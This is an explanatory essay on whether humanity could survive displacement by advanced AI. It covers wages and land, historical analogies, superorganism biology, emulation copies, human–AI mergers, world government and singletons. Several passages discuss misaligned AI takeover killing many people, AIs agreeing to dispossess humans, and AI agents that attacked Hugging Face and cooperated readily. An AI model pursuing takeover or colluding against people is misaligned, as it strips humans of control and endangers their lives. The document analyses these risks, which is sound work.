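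This works only while AI hours are scarce. If anyone can supply another AI hour for $1, companies will keep adding them until the price falls towards $1 and the translator's wage towards $0.10. Comparative advantage ensures that people and machines can both gain from trade, but not that a person's share of the gain will be enough to buy food. There may even be no trade, because hiring someone and checking her work can cost more than the $0.10 an hour her work would earn.

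*The benevolence of the butcher* warns against assuming that advanced AI will affect workers as earlier technologies did. Since the industrial revolution, machines have increased how much each worker can produce, so factory owners have still needed workers. They would not need workers if a machine could do the whole job. Some jobs, such as priest or live musician, might survive because customers want a human, but those customers would still need a source of income.

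AI would also make many things cheaper. If clothes and medicine cost a tenth of what they do now, ten cents would buy what a dollar buys today. Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it and machines could use it too.

Growing one person's food takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland today. Solar panels averaging 10 watts per square metre over day and night would generate 20 kilowatts on the same land, or about 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would sell for about $8,800. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for ten cents an hour earns $200. Even after paying for the panels, an AI company could probably outbid her for the land many times over. It would use deserts first, so farmland would be at risk only if demand for power exceeded what unfarmed land could supply.

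### What 1 per cent of a huge economy buys

People who own property are in a very different position. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and humans own just 1 per cent of it. They then have

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

times as much as the whole economy contains today. World output is now about $14,000 per person a year. Ten times that, shared equally among the same number of people, would be about $140,000 each, which would easily cover $8,800 for land. Humans could thus lose 99 per cent of the economy and still be much richer than they are now.

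The shares would probably not be equal. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that once AI does all the work, everyone will have equally good investment advice and their capital will grow at the same rate. After a thousandfold increase, a person with $10,000 would have $10 million, but a person with nothing would still have nothing. Without a job to earn money to invest, that person would depend on charity or the state.

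Human owners might also lose their share. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that although humanity could live as a class of investors, this probably won't happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at first. One reason is that people spend some of their returns, whereas machines that owned property might reinvest nearly all of theirs.

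Even a steady 1 per cent might not be enough if land became more expensive as the economy grew. Let *s* be the human share of all income, *b* the fraction of that income people spend on land, and *a* the fraction that the economy as a whole spends on land. If everyone pays the same price, people can afford this fraction of the land:

*s* × *b* / *a*

With *s* at 1 per cent, *b* at 50 per cent and *a* at 20 per cent, people get 2.5 per cent of the land. Crops now cover about 10 per cent, so people who were ten times richer by the usual measure would have to grow their food on a quarter as much land. They might manage this with better greenhouses or factory-made food, but they would need cheap energy to do so.

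High land prices threaten mainly people who don't own land. A farmer who owns her fields doesn't need to bid for them, and a rise in their value makes her richer. She can survive even if nobody needs her labour, as long as someone enforces her title and nobody taxes the land at its new market value.

### Neanderthals, horses, apes, bees and conquered peoples

Nobody has seen a more capable intelligence share a planet with humans, so people often argue from analogies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects analogous cases because some forecasters think it is best to start with how often similar things have happened. He admits that AI more capable than humans is in a real sense unprecedented.

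Several human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and only ours remains. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread across Europe. If modern humans were the cause, which is still disputed, then a rival can drive an intelligent species extinct without planning to. But the two species hunted the same animals and lived in the same places, whereas machines don't need food. There were also perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of Neanderthals, so a modest disadvantage could have wiped them out. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

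Horses are a better guide to wages. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The ten-cent wage would put people in the same position. But horses owned no land, could not vote and did not choose whether to breed, and their owners bred fewer of them. People keep most of the remaining horses because they are fond of them and enjoy riding them.

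Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans show what it is like to depend on a more capable species that cares about them slightly. Few people want them extinct, and laws protect them, but all are endangered, partly because people want their forests for timber and farms. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because apes had no influence over how humans developed, whereas people are designing AI and can try to make it care. It may also be too optimistic, because people feel for apes partly due to their resemblance to humans, and an AI might have no such feelings for us.

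People look after honeybees, even without affection for them, because they make honey and pollinate crops. This protection depends on bees being hard to replace. Many wild bees are in decline, and if a cheap machine pollinated crops better, farmers would have less reason to keep hives. The analogy between bees and humans therefore assumes that humans would remain useful, but the argument for displacement starts from the claim that they would not.

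The conquest of the Americas is the only one of these cases in which the weaker side had laws, property and treaties. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics carried by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Colonists took much of the land, often by breaking treaties. Some peoples disappeared, but many survived and have since won back some rights. The conquest shows that legal title may not protect people from a stronger power that wants their land, and that even enormous losses can fall short of extinction. But the conquerors were human. They wanted workers, had children with the people they conquered, and some could be shamed by appeals to a shared religion or morality. They also needed the same air, water and climate, so they had no reason to make the continent uninhabitable.

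These cases suggest that a weaker group is most at risk of dying out when it is small, has nothing the stronger group wants, and lives on land the stronger group can use. Humanity is not small now, but it could meet the other two conditions. None of the cases gives a probability of human extinction.

### Would machines have any reason to keep people?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people, but he thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He warns that his notes are quick and very speculative. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* took a similar view, putting the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99. Greenblatt adds that the exact figure should not change what most people do about AI. This is reasonable for someone deciding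 whether to prevent a takeover, since mass death and extinction are both terrible, but the difference matters a great deal when the question is whether the species would survive.

One argument for survival is that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of the resources available to a civilisation that could use the whole solar system. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines could leave the planet alone and still collect almost all of that light.

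The reply is that the machines would still need a reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so took few of their resources. A billionaire could give $10 to almost anyone who asked, but usually doesn't. Sparing the Earth would also take a larger share of the machines' resources at the beginning, when nearly all their factories, mines and power stations would be on it. If people could survive the first few decades of expansion, they might be much safer afterwards, though the climate or farmland might already be damaged.

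An AI would need to care about people only slightly to keep them alive, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Developers try to train AI systems to care about people, and the systems learn from human writing, much of which values human life. Even a poor attempt at alignment might leave a weak preference for keeping humans alive. An AI could also want to preserve people for study, as biologists preserve rare species.

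However, an AI with slightly distorted human values might keep recordings of human minds instead of people, or breed creatures that are easier to please. It might also keep a few thousand people in a reserve and use the rest of the planet. Humanity would then survive by the definition of extinction used here, though nearly everyone would have died. Rivalry among AIs might protect people if one of the AIs was on their side, but a hostile one might take humans hostage.

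An AI might also keep people around in case it later found a use for them, even if machines did every job better. If that use was scientific, though, a small number of people might be enough. Fighting people could be worse for the AI than leaving them alone, since desperate groups can do a lot of damage to a stronger enemy. But a more capable AI would find it easier both to kill people and to avoid them, so greater ability doesn't settle which it would choose.

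AIs might respect humans' legal rights out of self-interest. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs legal rights to own themselves and make contracts. An AI that could get much of what it wanted lawfully would have less reason to revolt. AIs that relied on property law to deal with one another might also hesitate to rob humans, because each could fear being robbed next.

Sceptics doubt that laws would protect humans from stronger AIs, and ask whether chimpanzees could have written laws that kept people out of their forests. Humans are better placed than chimpanzees, since they already have courts and would write the first laws for AI, but it is unclear who would enforce those laws once machines were stronger. Pensioners today are far weaker than the rest of society but can still rely on the law, partly because most other citizens expect to grow old. AIs would not expect to become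 human, and they could agree on property rules that excluded humans, as colonial governments often excluded the people whose land they took.

The law would probably protect people best if many AIs had roughly equal power and none could be sure of winning a fight. It would protect them poorly if one AI dominated, or if the AIs could easily single out humans and agree to dispossess only them. People would also have to establish their rights while they could still enforce them. They might not recognise that deadline, because there may be no clear moment at which people lose control, as Benjamin Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

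## What would humanity need in order to work as a superorganism?

Laws could protect people from stronger machines only if somebody enforced them, which would be hard while humanity is divided among rival states and companies. According to the either-or claim, people can avoid displacement only by becoming about as unified as the parts of a superorganism. Biologists have studied how cells and insects became that unified, so we can ask how far humanity is from such unity and what it would need to get there.

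In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new, higher-level individual. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all plants and animals descend, single cells gave rise to animals, and some insects formed colonies. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts such a group as an individual if it is stable and physically discrete, and if its parts depend on one another, pursue common reproductive goals, and have little conflict.

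### How cells and insects became parts

The genes in an animal's cells reach the next generation only through its eggs or sperm, so a liver cell's genes do best if the cell keeps the body healthy. Honeybee workers are in a similar position because they pass on their genes mostly through their mother, the queen. The colony also reproduces as a unit, when a swarm leaves to found a new one. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey points out that colonies differ, leave offspring colonies and resemble their parent colonies. Natural selection can therefore act on whole colonies as it acts on single animals.

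Once the parts share a fate, they can divide labour. A skin cell doesn't have to be good at reproducing, and a worker ant can be excellent at carrying leaves even if its body is the wrong shape for founding a colony. Specialists also have little to gain by leaving, since they can't survive alone.

Cheating is still possible. A cell that mutates and keeps dividing can become a cancer, which spreads within the body while killing it. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and each worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. Other workers eat most of these eggs, which biologists call worker policing. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* describes how the interests of colony members can still clash over how much to feed male and female young, even while they forage together smoothly. A superorganism can therefore tolerate some internal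 conflict, as long as there is very little.

### Hamilton's rule and eight billion strangers

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained why an animal might give up offspring of its own to help another. In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology*, helping spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Suppose a bird gives up one chick to help another bird raise three more. If the other bird is her full sister, *r* is 0.5 and *r* × *b* is 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gives up, so helping spreads. If the other bird is a first cousin, *r* is 0.125 and *r* × *b* is only 0.375. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for helping to spread.

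The cells of a young animal are copies of one fertilised egg, so *r* is 1 and their interests coincide almost completely. Insect colonies began as families in which the mother had a single mate. Bourke explains that a daughter in such a family is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring (0.5 on average), so she passes on more of her genes by staying to help if she can add more siblings than she would have had offspring.

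Two people picked at random from the whole world have an *r* of about zero, even though people share nearly all their DNA. Serious Science's *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton’s rule* explains that *r* measures how much more alike two individuals are than a random pair from the population. A gene that everyone carries doesn't become more common when its carriers help one another. With *r* at zero, no benefit to a stranger, however large, can satisfy Hamilton's rule. Kinship binds people to their families and, much more weakly, to others with recent shared ancestry, and it may even set them against the rest of humanity.

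Natural selection doesn't reliably produce loyalty to the species either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* recounts how this idea lost favour in the 1960s, when George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups is a weak force. A selfish member of a generous group benefits from the others' help without giving any, and so leaves more offspring than they do.

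Hamilton's rule restricts self-sacrifice, but unrelated individuals can still cooperate when both gain. Two microbes from very different lineages even became a single individual when they formed the complex cell. They were bound together because neither could reproduce without the other anymore.

Selection among groups can overcome competition inside them. Rainey reports an experiment that imposed a common fate on two strains of bacteria, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance, which looks yellow, and used each to start two new ones. The yellow mixtures lasted through all 35 rounds. When the researchers picked the survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over completely.

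But this worked because there were many groups and someone outside them to do the selecting. A superorganism containing all of humanity would have no rivals of its own kind and leave no offspring, so selection among such superorganisms could not shape it. People would have to design it, with no failed versions to learn from.

### Norms, gods, laws and markets

People nevertheless cooperate in groups far larger than any family. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) traces the largest political unit of each period over the last 12,000 years. Earlier hunter-gatherers lived in bands of 25 to 40 people, and several bands made up a tribe. The Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, the first Persian empire had 17 to 35 million, and China had passed a billion by 1982.

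Part of the explanation is that humans can tell from clothes, an accent or a hairstyle that a stranger belongs to their group, whereas in most primate societies members recognise each other as individuals. Human groups also use gossip and exclusion to punish people who break their norms. This works well in a village, where people notice what their neighbours do. Religion may help enforce norms even when nobody else can see, if believers think a god is watching.

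States do something similar with police and courts. Suppose a rule-breaker stands to gain *g*, the police catch a fraction *q* of offenders, and the penalty is *f*. A purely selfish person will obey when

*q* × *f* > *g*

A factory that would save $1 million by dumping waste faces a $10 million fine if it is caught. If inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the expected fine is only $500,000, so the factory will dump the waste. If they catch one in five, the expected fine is $2 million, and the factory does better to obey. Law can therefore make cooperation profitable even when *r* is zero. But inspectors cost money and may take bribes, so somebody has to watch them too. A state also gives the power to punish to a few people, whereas bees police one another.

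Markets get strangers to cooperate by paying them, so no loyalty is necessary. A baker feeds customers she may dislike and buys flour from people she has never met. But buyers and sellers can ignore harm to anyone outside the deal. According to Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the economist Lisi Krall compares farming societies with the insects that farm, and asks whether human culture is still strong enough to control what she calls "the economic superorganism". Her question resembles the fear behind gradual disempowerment, since an economy can become tightly integrated without serving the people in it.

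All these substitutes are weaker between countries than within them. No world police force can arrest a great power, so states have to rely largely on treaties and threats.

### Are human societies superorganisms already?

The sociologist Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism in the 19th century. The comparison later fell into disrepute, but some biologists have revived it in the last two decades. Carmel proposes that human society is now undergoing a major transition, driven by culture and technology. He bases this on three features that have grown in human society, as they did during the transitions to animals and insect colonies: group size, the specialisation of members, and their inability to live apart from the group.

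Human societies have become much more specialised. Carmel estimates that early hunter-gatherer societies had two to four roles, while a US government list has 5,412 occupations. People have also become less able to leave their society. A few members of a band could walk away and start a new one, and Polynesians settled Easter Island without further help from home. Very few city dwellers today could do the same. If all of humanity counts as one network, it is about as large as the largest insect colonies, though it has fewer members than most animals have cells.

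Carmel also lists common objections. Humans learn, adapt and care about their freedom far more than cells or ants do. They are often selfish. In large societies they also belong to many groups at once, which divides their loyalties. For example, a Catholic engineer may owe loyalty to her church, union, employer and country, whose interests differ.

A more basic objection is that human societies, unlike beehives, don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* accepts that people have come to depend on one another but denies that this makes a society reproduce, and notes that humans have no separate reproductive caste. Rainey says that one society replacing another is much like grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. Carmel and colleagues end their collection of papers on the subject with one by Daniel McShea, who doubts that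 a human transition has happened, is happening or will happen soon. They describe the whole field as still largely speculative.

On the strict biological definition, the critics are right that humanity is not a superorganism. It might still be able to act as one, as an army can without producing offspring armies. But shared reproduction keeps conflict low in bodies and beehives. People lack it, so they would have to get their unity from agreement or force, and keep renewing it.

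Corning argues for a global superorganism mainly on the grounds that humanity needs one. He argues that humans succeeded as a species by cooperating to produce benefits none could get alone, which he calls positive synergy. He thinks people now increasingly share a common fate, and that their survival depends on a new global social contract.

A shared danger is a good reason to cooperate, but a much weaker one than a shared reproductive fate. A heart cannot outlive the body, but a rich country may expect to survive a famine that ruins a poor one. Even when a disaster would hurt everyone, each country does best if the others pay to prevent it. So even if Corning is right about what humanity needs, that is no reason to expect humanity to achieve it.

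### Copies that accept deletion

This kind of unity might be much easier for machines to achieve. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), published by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), considers emulations, software models that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do almost any human job. One emulation could have millions of copies. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

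Shulman thinks some human minds, if emulated, would already be willing to be deleted. A person may think it enough that someone with her memories and character carries on. If a copy made last night still exists, she would then see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

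This willingness would let a company save an emulation while it was fresh, run a new copy for each short job, and delete the copy before it tired. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold. The company could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices. Once competition had driven wages down to the cost of running a copy, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid their rivals for computers.

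Copies could also trust one another. Testers could examine a saved mind thoroughly, and every copy of it would start with the same loyalties. Copies that agreed to deletion after a limited time would not live long enough for their values to drift.

Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which one side can destroy the other but will lose 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. Ordinary people on that side would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism might regard the same losses as routine. Recovering would take tenfold growth, or about 3.3 doublings, so if it could double its numbers every month, it would be back to full strength in less than four months.

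If machines could coordinate like this and people could not, human groups would have rivals that never went on strike, needed little supervision and feared death much less. A country that banned such machines might fall behind one that allowed them, which would strengthen the claim that those who abstain lose out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of them copies of one model, cooperated readily, which is some evidence that present AI can behave this way. But those agents weren't emulations, and cooperation during one test doesn't show that copies would stay loyal for years.

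This kind of unity also has weaknesses. Identical copies make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Frequent resetting keeps copies from drifting, but it also erases what they have learned unless someone saves a new version and tests it again. A superorganism without internal conflict may still fight other superorganisms.

People could also use such machines. Shulman suggests that two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. Any inspector could warn the public about a violation, and regular resets would stop the team from carrying military secrets home. Many states could join the arrangement, which might eventually work as a world government. Shulman notes that such a government could protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny, so he recommends choosing and testing the earliest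 emulations very carefully. If people kept control over which minds could be copied, they might not have to become as united as the machines, but they would still have to agree on who exercised that control.

### Humans as mitochondria

People might also combine with machines into a single individual instead of competing with them. Rainey's 2023 paper describes a simple way this could happen. A law would require everyone to carry an AI device and parents to have the contents of theirs copied to a new device for each child. The pairs of person and device would differ, some would have more children than others, and children would inherit both genes and software from their parents. Natural selection could then act on each pair as a unit, and over time the partners could become unable to survive apart.

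Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier developed the idea in an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) includes parts of the article. They imagine an AI spread across society, advising people and mediating between them. It learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do, though it doesn't reproduce. In further extracts published by SciVillage (2025), they compare the result to the complex cell. AI would become the centre for information, coordinating human memory and decisions, while humans would supply energy, bodies and reproduction. They concede the comparison is imperfect, because the complex cell came from two independent lineages, whereas people made AI.

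Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) addresses this difference. In an "autogenic" transition, a lineage produces something new from within itself and then comes to inherit it as part of a larger individual. Rainey has no biological example of a completed merger between a species and its own tools. His closest evidence that new lineages can start inside old ones is contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils. Each began as cells of one animal and now spreads and evolves on its own. These cancers harm their hosts, but in laboratory populations of microbes, cells that began as cheats have become part of how a group reproduces.

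Rainey considers three ways in which AI might become part of such an individual. An AI that never reproduces could become a lasting part of people's environment and affect which of them thrive. AI systems that reproduce on their own could form partnerships with people, as different species do with each other. Or children could inherit AI from their parents, as in his 2023 example, which he considers the clearest case. Today's chatbots broadly resemble the AI that never reproduces, and Rainey thinks this arrangement mostly falls short of a true individual because the person and the machine don't reproduce as a unit.

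Rainey and Hochberg call the question of whether humans and AI could form a new individual "more speculative" than present concerns about safety and alignment. In 2026 Rainey also described his analysis of humans and AI as speculative, though he considers how new individuals arise to be a general question. His 2023 paper was less cautious, calling such transitions "imminently realizable".

Natural selection on families would also be slow. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to human–AI pairs that have 5 per cent more children than everyone else. This group would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to make up half the population. Companies could change much faster. Rainey suggests that a firm might store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site, and recruit people to work with it. The new firm would resemble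 its parent, and the market would favour firms whose copies did well. He expects such firms to select and keep workers who comply with the AI's decisions.

### Would a merger preserve people?

Humans would continue to exist after a merger for as long as the larger individual needed them. The microbes that became mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, are now hugely numerous, but they have lost most of their genes and the nucleus controls much of what they do. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same "essential but subordinate role", and that having invented AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the merged individual regardless of where its parts came from.

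This would displace humanity without driving it extinct. People would still work, eat and have children, but something else would make decisions they once made. Hochberg takes a calmer view in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025). He says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many past transitions took autonomy away from the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of life. That stability belongs to the whole, so it is little comfort to someone who would be one of the parts. Both biologists want societies to steer the process, and the Santa Fe Institute lists keeping human agency among their aims.

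A subordinate role is also not necessarily permanent. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, descends from cells that had mitochondria but has lost them entirely, apparently after genes acquired from bacteria took over their one essential function. A merger would likewise protect people only until machines could function without them, as Butler foresaw.

The outcome would depend heavily on how the merger worked. A person with an AI implant that she could remove, and that only she controlled, would gain an ability without giving up control. If she could no longer hold a job or have children without it, and a company controlled its recommendations, she would be closer to the mitochondrion. The combined individual would not necessarily have a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes being a unit of evolution from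 having an integrated mind, so people might keep their own minds inside a system they could not direct.

### The price of unity

People who fear displacement mostly fear losing control of their lives. A superorganism meant to protect that control might take it away. Individual cells don't control what the body does, and the body kills many of those that stop cooperating. If humanity were organized this way, nearly everyone could be as powerless under other humans as they would be under machines.

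According to Rainey, a purely human transition would require a government to assign people to groups, let them have children only within their group, and forbid them to switch groups. Groups that met some target would split in two and replace those that failed. Rainey sees almost no chance that people would follow such rules voluntarily, because individuals would gain by breaking them, so some outside power would have to impose "draconian" rules permanently. The alternative is a society in which a single line of people has all the children and everyone else works for that line. He considers this infinitely unlikely, and "truly horrific" from the standpoint of anyone alive now.

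A global superorganism would also pose a political problem, because whoever suppresses conflict in it must be stronger than everyone else, and nobody could flee abroad or compare the system with a freer one. If people had to carry AI and pass it on, control over it would be tempting too. Rainey worries that a state or religious group might alter the software to serve its own ends.

Defenders can reply that people already give up some freedom to be safe. Laws against murder suppress one kind of conflict without dictating whom anyone marries, and Corning wants self-government, not rule by a queen. People might also accept severe restrictions if they believed the only alternative was extinction. But the case for accepting them holds only if the restrictions would work and there is no milder way to survive.

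The objection is therefore strongest against a superorganism in the biologists' sense. It has much less force if the word means any effective global cooperation, but then the either-or claim no longer requires humanity to resemble a beehive, and a treaty among free countries that still quarrel might be enough.

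## Is a superorganism the only alternative to displacement?

A treaty among free countries could substitute for a superorganism only if it limited competition. Some writers prefer full unity. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* describes a path on which humanity may become a superorganism, and argues that people could survive indefinitely by working out where evolution is heading and deliberately going there. Even if this is right, it shows only that becoming a superorganism would be enough for humanity to survive. It does not establish premise 4 of the either-or claim, that nothing less would be enough.

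According to PeaceVoice's *Humanity Has Two Choices*, the historian Arnold Toynbee thought nuclear weapons forced a similar choice on people, to unite politically or destroy themselves. So far they have done neither. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and the world still contains about 200 separate states. This shows that a third course can last for 80 years, but it doesn't refute Toynbee, because the weapons still exist and nobody would be here to look back on the record if people had destroyed themselves.

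Assadi's three conditions (world government, strong multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage) are also alternatives to displacement, and none of them requires a superorganism. He doubts that any of them is sure to arise or last.

### World government

Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state to define a world government as a body that successfully claims the sole right to use force everywhere. Such a government could ban a practice that benefits whoever adopts it but leads to an outcome nobody wants. A ban on fully automated armies, for example, would bind every country at once, so none would fall behind by obeying. Citizens could still disagree, compete in business and vote for rival parties, as they do in any large democracy.

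No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the growth of human groups from bands to superpowers may suggest that a world state comes next. International bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can help countries with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help from those it thinks are building weapons, but it cannot use force against them. A new religion or ideology might succeed where these bodies have not. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600 predicting which state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

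One country might also conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15 per cent to perhaps 95. The 95 per cent figure seems too high. Relative to the output of the rest of the world, Britain's output grew roughly 17-fold, from about 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. The same growth would take a country from 15 per cent of world output to about 76, and reaching 95 would require more than 100-fold growth. A country whose AI did all its work might manage that, unless several countries automated at about the same time.

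Even a huge economic lead might not let one country conquer the others. North Korea, whose economy Assadi puts at about a twentieth of South Korea's, can deter its neighbour with nuclear weapons and with artillery aimed at Seoul. But if one country learned to stop nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others without being much richer.

A world government might also collapse. Assadi notes that one lasting a million years would still cover only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. This matters less if the question is how to get through the arrival of advanced AI rather than who shapes the whole future, because a few centuries of stable government might be plenty for that.

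### Coordination without a ruler

In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, found a way to prevent overfishing without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best spots. They policed the system themselves. States sometimes do something similar, as when they agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Strong multilateral coordination would mean agreeing on and enforcing limits for any practice that competition rewards but almost nobody wants.

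Two obstacles can stop even rational governments from reaching agreements that would benefit all of them. Each may know things about its own strength that it can't prove without giving away military secrets. They may also be unable to convince each other that they will keep their word. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the land. But the land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more the next year, so its rival might prefer to fight now.

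Technology could reduce both problems. AI assistants might help leaders negotiate, and reliable lie detectors could show whether they were bluffing. Countries could also pay large deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty. This would avoid having to collect a fine from a great power, although somebody would have to hold the money. More speculatively, rivals could jointly build robots that enforce their agreement.

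Assadi warns that technology could also make cheating easier. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection and tried to make it look honest to expert readers. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi is not persuaded, because a large neural network may be as hard to read or deliberately rewrite as a brain. Even if the futurists are right, people would benefit only if the machines kept their promises to humans as well as to one another.

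Agreements would also be easier to reach if people wanted the same things. Richer people may have less to gain from fighting over wealth, and better evidence might settle some political disputes. But the effect of wealth depends on how quickly people become satisfied with what they have, and that rate could change. Moral disagreements might also remain no matter how much evidence people have.

### Safety behind a strong defence

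Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents. Farmers had no ships that could reach the islands, so the islanders had an overwhelming defensive advantage without having to defeat the farmers, negotiate with them or coordinate.

Better ships ended that advantage. A few islanders still live by hunting and gathering, but they now depend on the Indian government's ban on outside visitors. A defence based on the limits of other people's technology can disappear when that technology improves, leaving the weaker group to rely on the stronger one's restraint.

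Some futurists expect defence to beat attack in the very long run because space is so large. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so no group could attack its neighbours. Until then, people who wanted to live uncompetitively would have to compete hard enough to survive, and still want to live that way at the end. Assadi leaves open whether technology will eventually favour defence and whether people would make such a long sacrifice.

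Nuclear weapons already give some countries a partial defensive advantage, because few enemies would dare to invade a country that has them. But these weapons protect a country only against other countries. They would not prevent its own companies from replacing workers with AI, or stop an AI built in its laboratories from seizing control.

### Putting a number on failure

Written out in full, Assadi's lower bound, which assumes that competition wins whenever all three conditions fail, is:

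P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Suppose the three factors are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Their product is about 0.39, so someone who accepts these values should give an evolutionary future at least a 39 per cent chance. For the bound to fall below 5 per cent, three equal factors would each have to be less than about 0.37 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Each condition would then need more than about a 63 per cent chance of arising, even after the ones before it had failed.

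That requirement is demanding because the failures are probably correlated. States that distrust one another too much to form a common government are also likely to struggle with treaties, so the second factor should be higher than it would be if we knew nothing about the first.

The illustrative 39 per cent still isn't the probability of human extinction, and several adjustments separate the two:

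- People might go extinct or lose control to AI before competition could decide the future. Assadi allows for this by multiplying by one minus the chance of such an event. If that chance is 20 per cent, 0.39 falls to about 0.31.
- Competition might not win every time the three conditions fail. Habits and institutions can survive for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. If competition wins three times in four, 0.31 becomes about 0.24.
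- People might survive an evolutionary future, as they survived the spread of farming. If one such future in ten killed everyone, the contribution to extinction would be about 0.024, or 2.4 per cent.

Extinction after an AI takeover belongs to the 20 per cent that the first adjustment removed, so anyone who wants a total would have to add it separately. The last two adjustments are also guesses, because nobody has good data for either. A reader who thought half of all evolutionary futures were fatal would get 12 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent.

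The bound could also be too low. A world government might let competition continue, or might ban the wrong things because it did not understand their long-term effects. Assadi accepts that people need a great deal of knowledge as well as coordination to choose their future, and leaves open whether they can get that knowledge.

### One decision-maker at the top

World government is one kind of singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a moral code, if it required its followers to favour one another and enough people followed it that everyone else gained by joining.

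In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that if undirected evolution leads to disaster by default, people can avoid that disaster in the long run only by controlling their own evolution, and that this requires a singleton. The claim resembles premise 4 but is much less demanding, because the members of a singleton can pursue conflicting aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. The agency at the top only has to be able to settle the few conflicts that threaten everyone.

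A friendly superintelligent machine could also be a singleton. Bostrom suggests that people might hardly notice it in daily life, because it could enforce a few rules and otherwise leave them alone. Those rules might include a ban on building dangerous rivals. If the machine were well aligned, people could be safe without becoming more united.

But this would also be a partial displacement, since a machine would make the most important decisions and nobody could overrule it. Assadi would still count humanity as having chosen its future if some group of humans had set the machine's goals. But that group might be a dozen people in one company, and most people would then have had no say in the choice.

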